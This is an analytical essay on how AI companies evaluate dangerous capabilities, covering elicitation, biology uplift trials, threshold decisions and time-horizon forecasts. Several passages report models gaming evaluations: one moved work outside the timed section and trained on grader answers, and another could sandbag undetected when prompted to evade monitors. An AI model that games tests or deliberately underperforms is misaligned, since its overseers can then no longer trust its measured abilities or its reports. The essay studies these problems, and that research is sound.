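The choice of scaffold made a larger difference. In one task, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled human work, and 300-fold with forty hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, far beyond the forty-hour mark.

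Scores can also be misleadingly high. On a task that measured how fast a program ran, Mythos Preview moved the real work outside the part the test timed. On another task, it found the answers the grader used and trained on them. Anthropic was able to exclude these runs from the final scores only because it had checked the records of individual runs. The same check can reveal failures caused by a broken tool or a refusal.

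Sometimes a model fails a test at a step that has little to do with the ability being tested, and its low score then doesn't show that it lacks that ability. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the industrial equipment, so UK AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show a weakness at attacking such equipment. A newer version of the model then completed the attack in 3 out of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

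### Models that hold back

The methods described so far assume that the model performs as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues found that models may recognise a test, but this undermines an inability argument only if the model then does badly on purpose.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called such sandbagging hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show that it can underperform undetected but not whether it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found that the model's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information,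 which makes reading that reasoning a weaker check.

Repeating the test does not rule out deliberate failure, because a model that intends to fail can do so every time. A better check is to train the model on successful examples of the task, which should bring out an ability it has been concealing. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could resist this training only if its abilities had increased suddenly, and that steady progress across a family of models is some evidence against such a jump. But the training can fail to bring out an ability even if the model is not resisting. The examples may be poor, or they may solve the task in a way that the model cannot learn, even though it could have found its own way.

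### Do company reports support their claims?

Until mid-2025 the leading companies mostly justified releasing their models by saying that the models lacked dangerous abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the published results did not support that claim. According to Stein-Perlman, the companies did not explain why the results were reassuring when the models often scored well, and their elicitation was poor.

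On biology, OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four tests, and that the fourth was close to saturation. It described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain why it thought they could not do so already. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and that Claude Sonnet 4 was not, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests it had based these judgments on. On cyberattacks, OpenAI cited insufficient success on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. One of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have concerned it.

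The examples of poor elicitation are more striking:

- Meta tested a model on a set of cyber tasks and got a score of 5%. Other researchers repeated the test with better elicitation and got 100%.
- Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on some AI research tasks on which METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable.
- Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the figure rose to about 0.72.

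Stein-Perlman picked these cases by hand because the companies published too little for a systematic check, so the cases do not show how common such gaps are. They also do not show that any of the models was dangerous. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not, but objects that Meta's test could not support that conclusion. Stein-Perlman also faults OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten attempts and count one success as a pass, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved substantially with little effort. Even that rule would have missed some capable models, because a model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

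A few months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) more systematically assessed the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the reports included full details of elicitation, a sample question, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others, although the human scores for one test came from a harder version.

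An easy test format hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on a virology test that asked for a single right answer. On a harder version that asked for every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The study supports Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations but is somewhat less critical of the companies. Each report included useful details that the others left out. Together, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, though a report usually met far fewer for any one test. The companies could fix much of the problem by adopting one another's best reporting practices. The study covered only question sets, so it did not assess red-teaming or uplift trials, which the companies may also have relied on.

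One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that a model can do very well on current tests and still be of limited practical use, because the tests require neither long-term memory nor continual learning. If so, poor elicitation matters less, because even a perfect score would prove little. But a developer that accepts this argument can hardly cite low scores on the same tests as proof of safety, since the argument implies that the tests are nearly worthless for measuring ability. The reader also could not see why Anthropic judged one of its two models possibly dangerous and the other not.

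By August 2025, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all stopped claiming that their most powerful models lacked dangerous biological abilities. They accepted that the models might have them, and rested their case on safeguards instead. Reporting has improved in places. Anthropic disclosed both the 200,000-token error and the result from the better scaffold, and said that its saturated research tasks no longer counted as evidence of inability. In March 2026 AISI noted that some organisations had begun to publish the limits they set on tokens, time and cost, though not consistently. Without those limits, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test that was too short. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the same point about academic work, treating any claim about ability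 that omits the elicitation as a claim about one test configuration.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are now much narrower than they were in 2024. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in a range of other systems. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and strengthened its safeguards before releasing it.

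## Do high biology scores show that a model could help make a weapon?

Biology is the clearest case of what Anthropic called the "zone of ambiguity", where high scores don't show whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic's models came close to thresholds, and the company was unsure whether they had crossed them. It had hoped that any crossing would be clear, with evidence it could show to governments and rivals.

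Anthropic has two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did, and focuses on stronger groups, such as a team with expert backing and moderate resources. A model could be past CB-1 and well short of CB-2, because explaining published science takes different skills from inventing something new.

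### High marks on paper

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the whole range of evidence on one model, from automatically graded question sets to trials with people. For each test, the company named a result that it would consider notable.

| Test | Result | Notable if | Notable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.574 | at least 0.221, the experts' average | Yes |
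| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | above 0.80 | Yes |
| Protocol trial: critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 on average | below 1.8 on average | No |
| Expert ratings from 0 to 4, for CB-1 | median of 2 | median of 2 or more | Yes |
| Expert ratings from 0 to 4, for CB-2 | no 4s | a third of experts give a 4 | No |

The virology score looks the most alarming, since the model got 2.6 times the average mark of human experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model, also beat the experts on this test, with a score of 0.397, and Anthropic kept it under ordinary safeguards. If that decision was right, models that are not dangerous routinely pass the test, so another pass is only weak evidence that a model could be the adviser that beginners usually lack. Anthropic now reports the score only to follow the trend.

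A narrow pass on the long tasks is also weak evidence. Mythos Preview cleared the line on the first task by 0.01. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, was stronger overall but scored 0.77, below the line. Anthropic did not take the lower score as a sign of lower ability. It explained that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned credit under the marking scheme. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a model's style of answering can move it across the line in either direction.

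### Eighteen ways to fail

In the harder protocol trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons to write complete laboratory instructions for a difficult published virology procedure. They had 16 hours. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

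People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Every protocol had at least two. This is reassuring about the model as it was then, because the participants were trained biologists and one critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail. Even with a perfect protocol, they would still have had to do laboratory work that experts find difficult.

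The improvement from one model to the next is less reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that all 18 failures were equally likely and independent of one another. If the average number of failures is m, the chance of a protocol with none is

(1 − m/18)¹⁸

This gives a 0.03% chance of a flawless protocol for Opus 4.6, 0.7% for Mythos Preview, and 15% at Anthropic's threshold of 1.8. On these assumptions, the chance rose about 27-fold between the two models, which were released roughly two months apart, but stayed below 1%. One analyst could cite the 27-fold increase and another the 0.7%. Neither figure is an estimate of what would happen in practice, because real failures are neither equally likely nor independent.

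The groups were also small, and the trend is uneven. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those with Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. That extra day could account for some of the gap, as could differences in skill between groups of ten.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, with tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the protocols that biologists wrote with its help. The biologists' training therefore seems to have added little on this task, and someone without that training might have obtained a protocol of similar quality, though it would still have failed. These five runs weaken the usual reassurance in a trial like this, which is that a beginner would do worse than a PhD.

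### What the experts' ratings mean

More than a dozen specialists probed Mythos Preview and rated how much it would help someone plan a catastrophic attack. A 2 meant it gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. A 3 meant it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered insights that only a few people in the world could provide. The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. By Anthropic's criteria, these ratings were a meaningful signal that the model had reached CB-1, but not that it had reached CB-2.

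The CB-1 reading needs some care, because a model that saves experts time may not enable beginners to succeed. Several of the specialists found that the model helped most where the user knew least, which would make it especially useful to beginners. But one of them cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field, in which case beginners would also miss the most mistakes.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Examples of good guidance are evidence of what a model knows, but they don't show whether users could act on that guidance. Until 2026, there was very little public evidence about whether they could.

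### The laboratory trial

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave three reasons why it could not use test scores to estimate how much a model would help in the real world. It did not know how skilled attackers would be. It had to test models on substitutes for the dangerous task. And experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that lets someone turn a written method into a working experiment.

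A trial in a real laboratory can address the dispute about tacit knowledge. Anthropic said it had supported one but did not name it. It was probably the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had described six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund that trial, and four Anthropic employees helped design and run it.

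Hong and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

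Three of the tasks formed the core of the sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The median forecaster had expected 27% of the group with models to do so, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

Nine successes are too few to rule out that the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with models multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

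The split of the nine successful people between the groups also helps show how much the result should count. If the models made no difference, about half of the nine should have been in the group with models. If the models doubled the odds of success, about six should have been. The actual number was four, which is roughly 0.4 times as likely under a doubling as under no effect. This is modest evidence for the reassuring view. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a doubling at about 30%.

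People with models did better on other measures from the same trial. They got further on average, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. On the task of growing human cells, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Most likely, the models helped a little, but not enough for most people to finish.

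The models could give participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

Some participants may not have known how to use the models well. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, on tasks done entirely on a computer, beginners with models outperformed beginners with only the internet and, on some comparisons, experts. Beginners can evidently get a good deal of expert knowledge from a model, so the laboratory work itself, and the models'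 errors about it, are more likely obstacles than poor prompting. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Like other uplift trials, this one is only a loose guide to what an attacker could do. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work and didn't ask participants to combine the steps into one project, which made success easier than it would be in a real attempt. But an attacker could study in the evenings, which the trial forbade, and work for longer than eight weeks.

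### Why newer models arrived first

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026). Participants could use new models from the three companies as they appeared, but GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the final week. The results came out six months later, when Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6.

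Most of the delay came before anyone entered the laboratory. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Developers usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. The $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle, since building a leading set of biology questions costs a similar amount.

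METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any particular release, and using them to check what the quick tests mean. Adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. If a later trial found a large effect, a developer could tighten the safeguards on models it had already released. This would not work for models whose weights are public, and it assumes that a few months of higher risk would be tolerable. Still, repeated trials could show change over time, which one trial cannot. The 2025 trial gives a baseline of about 7% for beginners with the internet alone, and a jump from 5% to 25% in the group that also had a model would be hard to dismiss.

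### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic had made its main decision before the trial began. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger "level 3" safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, did not need them.

One trial helps explain the different treatment. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. Those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the internet-only score, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times. Anthropic's threshold for the stronger safeguards was 2.8 times.

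Opus 4 got the safeguards even though its result was below the line. The control group scored 25%, so the line, a ratio of 2.8, corresponded to a score of 70%. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63%, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either side, which included the line. For Sonnet 4, the margin was 11 points and its upper end was 53%, well short of 70%. Every participant with Opus 4 in the same trial made critical errors, so the result was no evidence that anyone could have carried out the plan.

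How much a model appears to help depends on what is measured. Models of the same generation multiplied scores for a written plan by about 2.5, but in the laboratory trial they probably multiplied success at a typical task by closer to 1.4. Someone who gave most weight to planning would therefore place a model near the danger threshold, while someone who thought a lack of practical skill held attackers back would place it much further away.

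OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer to carry out tasks. It treated the product as "high" capability in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic has since required the stronger safeguards for any model at least as capable overall as Opus 4, and it compares models using the quick automated tests. It keeps the expensive uplift trials mainly for weaker models that might not need the safeguards. That is a sensible use of money, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. Anthropic doesn't need to establish whether a new top model has reached CB-1, because the answer would not change what it does. For Mythos Preview, it still found it "hard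 to be confident" either way.

The safeguards centre on automated filters that scan prompts and replies in real time and block dangerous material. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a general way around them. It also exempts some vetted users, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, because the filters would otherwise hinder legitimate research. Acting early therefore has real drawbacks, though they are much smaller than those of withholding a model.

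### A less certain "no" on new weapons

Anthropic still holds that its models fall short of CB-2, but it has become less sure. For Mythos Preview, it relied partly on a trial in which ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model tended to suggest complicated designs over simple ones, and it would elaborate on a user's bad idea without questioning it.

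Mythos Preview had stronger results on a narrower skill, predicting and designing genetic sequences. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had given 57 skilled people a task in this area, and the model did better on average than three quarters of them. Anthropic regards this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

With Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but placed it near the border and called the decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest single piece of evidence that it had crossed came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, in which six two-person teams designed a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. Each team paired someone skilled at using AI models with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist in three teams and a generalist in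 the other three. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the teams had done in 16 hours what would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams are too few to show it. If the ranking were pure luck, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

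The evidence that a model could not help make a weapon is also incomplete. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, tried to plan a catastrophe with Mythos 5, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Reviewers found the model weak at original ideas and poor at recovering from its mistakes. It sometimes identified a flaw in a request but proceeded anyway. However, Anthropic expected that better prompts and tools could fix some of the other faults, such as inventing citations and dropping constraints in long sessions. Anthropic also could not build and test the model's designs, so it did not know whether they would have worked.

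Anthropic again added safeguards without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology research, and planned to give vetted researchers access without those filters. But filters protect less well against CB-2 threats than CB-1 threats because the relevant attackers have more resources. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. It rated the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

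Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the published evidence, objected that the verdict depended mostly on experts' judgements of the model's weaknesses, and that these may have come from fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. Even if three randomly chosen experts all found a model unconvincing, up to 63% of all such experts could disagree, by the same calculation that applies to repeated failures on a test.

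The verdicts on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are also not directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 between them. The earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" a capable group, while the later wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, such as that of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic had already explained in the Mythos Preview system card that many models would meet the old wording if it were read literally, and that the company had always intended a stricter threshold.

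The change affects how to interpret a "no". Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances, which sounds like significant help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report similarly says that its models in general may give relevant attackers significant uplift and still not meet the threshold. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only one route to danger, the replacement of scarce experts. A model that made an existing team of experts much faster would also add to the risk.

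## How well do trends predict when a threshold will be crossed?

In Anthropic's harder protocol trial, biologists did worse with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, then better with Mythos Preview. Three results this uneven cannot show when a model will cross Anthropic's threshold. A forecast needs a longer series of results on one scale, and that scale has to remain usable as models improve a hundredfold or more. The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, so the measure is more informative about automated AI research than about biology.

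### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR's researchers introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They put together 170 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking which of four files is likely to contain a password. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The longest take around 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers set each task's length by how long the successful attempts took, then gave the tasks to 13 models released since 2019.

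For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve relating the length of a task to the chance of success. It can be written as

odds of success = (h ÷ t)ᵏ

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even, so the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that models could complete tasks about a fifth as long 80% of the time, which makes k about 0.86. On this curve, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

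The last step is to plot the leading models' horizons against their release dates, on an axis where each doubling takes up the same height. The points lay close to a straight line, which means that horizons grew exponentially. The line's slope gives a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019. In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time. The result depended heavily on the starting year and noticeably on which tasks were included. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

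| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

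Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is clearly faster than the old seven-month trend. But METR's January figure for models since 2024 was already shorter than 110 days, so the new estimate isn't evidence that growth kept speeding up during 2026.

The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR's revised figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a figure for Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. METR was running out of tasks the model could not do. It had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

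A few results can also shift the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

Many such errors leave the trend's slope unchanged because they affect every model alike. If all the tasks took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope would be wrong if METR had misjudged long tasks more than short ones. That is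 a real possibility, since people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and METR estimated the rest.

Better measurement would take a lot of human work. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that developers can train models on any task a computer can score, so results on such tasks tend to overstate how well models do on other tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that task length will remain a good measure of difficulty. A month-long software project often consists of shorter jobs, and a team of AI agents might finish it even if no single agent could manage the whole project.

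### How far the date moves

If the doubling time stays constant, a forecaster can calculate the date of a crossing from

months until crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold is reached. The table shows how long it would take to reach thresholds at different distances, and how far the date would shift if the current horizon were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3.

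| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is 2 times the current horizon | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Threshold is 10 times the current horizon | 12 months | 23 months |
| Threshold is 100 times the current horizon | 24 months | 47 months |
| Shift if the current horizon is off by 2.3 times | 4 months | 8 months |

An error in the current horizon shifts the predicted date by the same amount however far away the threshold is, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings left. Both errors matter when the threshold is two doublings away, but at seven doublings the error in the doubling time matters far more.

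Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, as a milestone. In March 2025 it was 7.6 doublings away. A seven-month doubling time put the crossing in August 2029, within their range of late 2028 to early 2031, but a 3.6-month doubling time would have put it in mid-2027. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were measuring horizons of up to 27 hours, which left only 2.6 doublings. The seven-month doubling time now puts the crossing in about June 2028, and the 3.6-month one puts it in September 2027. The gap between the two forecasts has shrunk from more than two years to nine months, but much less time is left to act on them.

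All of these dates assume that the doubling time will not change, and past data can't confirm that. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results. All four matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. A respectable argument holds that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, because a system that could do anything a person can do would have no upper limit on its horizon. But METR's author warns that forecasts based on this argument are very sensitive to how growth speeds up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the number that sets how much harder each doubling is than the last can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

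### When a jump comes from the scoring

A trend gives little warning if an ability can appear all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If dangerous abilities worked like this, a run of low scores would give no assurance that the next model would also score low.

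Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. For example, a task may have 20 steps and be scored as a failure if any one of them is wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the task | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

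When a model improves steadily at the steps of a task, a tester who counts only completed tasks sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues took arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 models had seemed to jump, measured how much of each answer was wrong, and found smooth improvement instead. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

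Jason Wei objected that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. His objection is stronger for weapons, where a protocol with one critical failure does not work. But a tester who also records partial progress, as AISI does when it counts the steps a model completes in The Last Ones, may still be able to predict a jump in the all-or-nothing score.

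But partial scores do not always help. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even under smooth scoring rules. To predict when such an ability will appear, a developer would need to know that level beforehand.

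The time horizon has a similar problem, because a tenfold increase in how long tasks take people does not always make them harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, so models crossed this easy range between 2023 and early 2025, and some of the apparent speed-up in those years probably came from the scale. The scale can't explain all of the fast growth, because horizons have since risen from about one hour to 27, doubling roughly every four months, though METR used different tasks for the later figure.

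### Tasks that a computer can mark

Software and mathematics are convenient for both testing and training AI models because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, requires a way to recognise success. Epoch AI, a research group, examined whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI ability and found that it had on three. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

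Time horizons differ between fields. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), science questions, contest mathematics and software all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes and doubling times of two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecaster who assumed that one curve covered every dangerous ability could be wrong by years.

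For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task whose results people have to judge. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of general ability.

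The sharpest criticism comes from the writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons inferred from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A 33-fold gap matters less than it seems to if it stays constant. It equals about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach any given level on real work about 18 months after they reached it on the tests. Part of the gap may also depend on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried models on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI measured its tasks by the speed of its own staff, the tasks would look much shorter than if it had timed outsiders.

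But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If so, the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time, and the predicted dates move later by years. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a growing gap. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones but improved at a similar rate on both. Naam's data come from real work, but four months at one company is limited evidence against that finding.

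### When the pace changes

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different series, covering pretraining, the much earlier stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better, and perplexity expresses the same quantity in another form. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use this quantity as a shared measure of progress and base safety standards on it.

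*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.022 over the next year, but at the new pace a fall of that size took about seven weeks.

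What happens next depends on why the line bent. If AI systems have begun to speed up the research, the faster pace may continue or increase. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, OpenAI would be catching up and the faster pace would be temporary. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the bend might be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers this unlikely but reports that OpenAI admits the test data are limited. The way models split text into pieces also changed during the series, which can affect the score.

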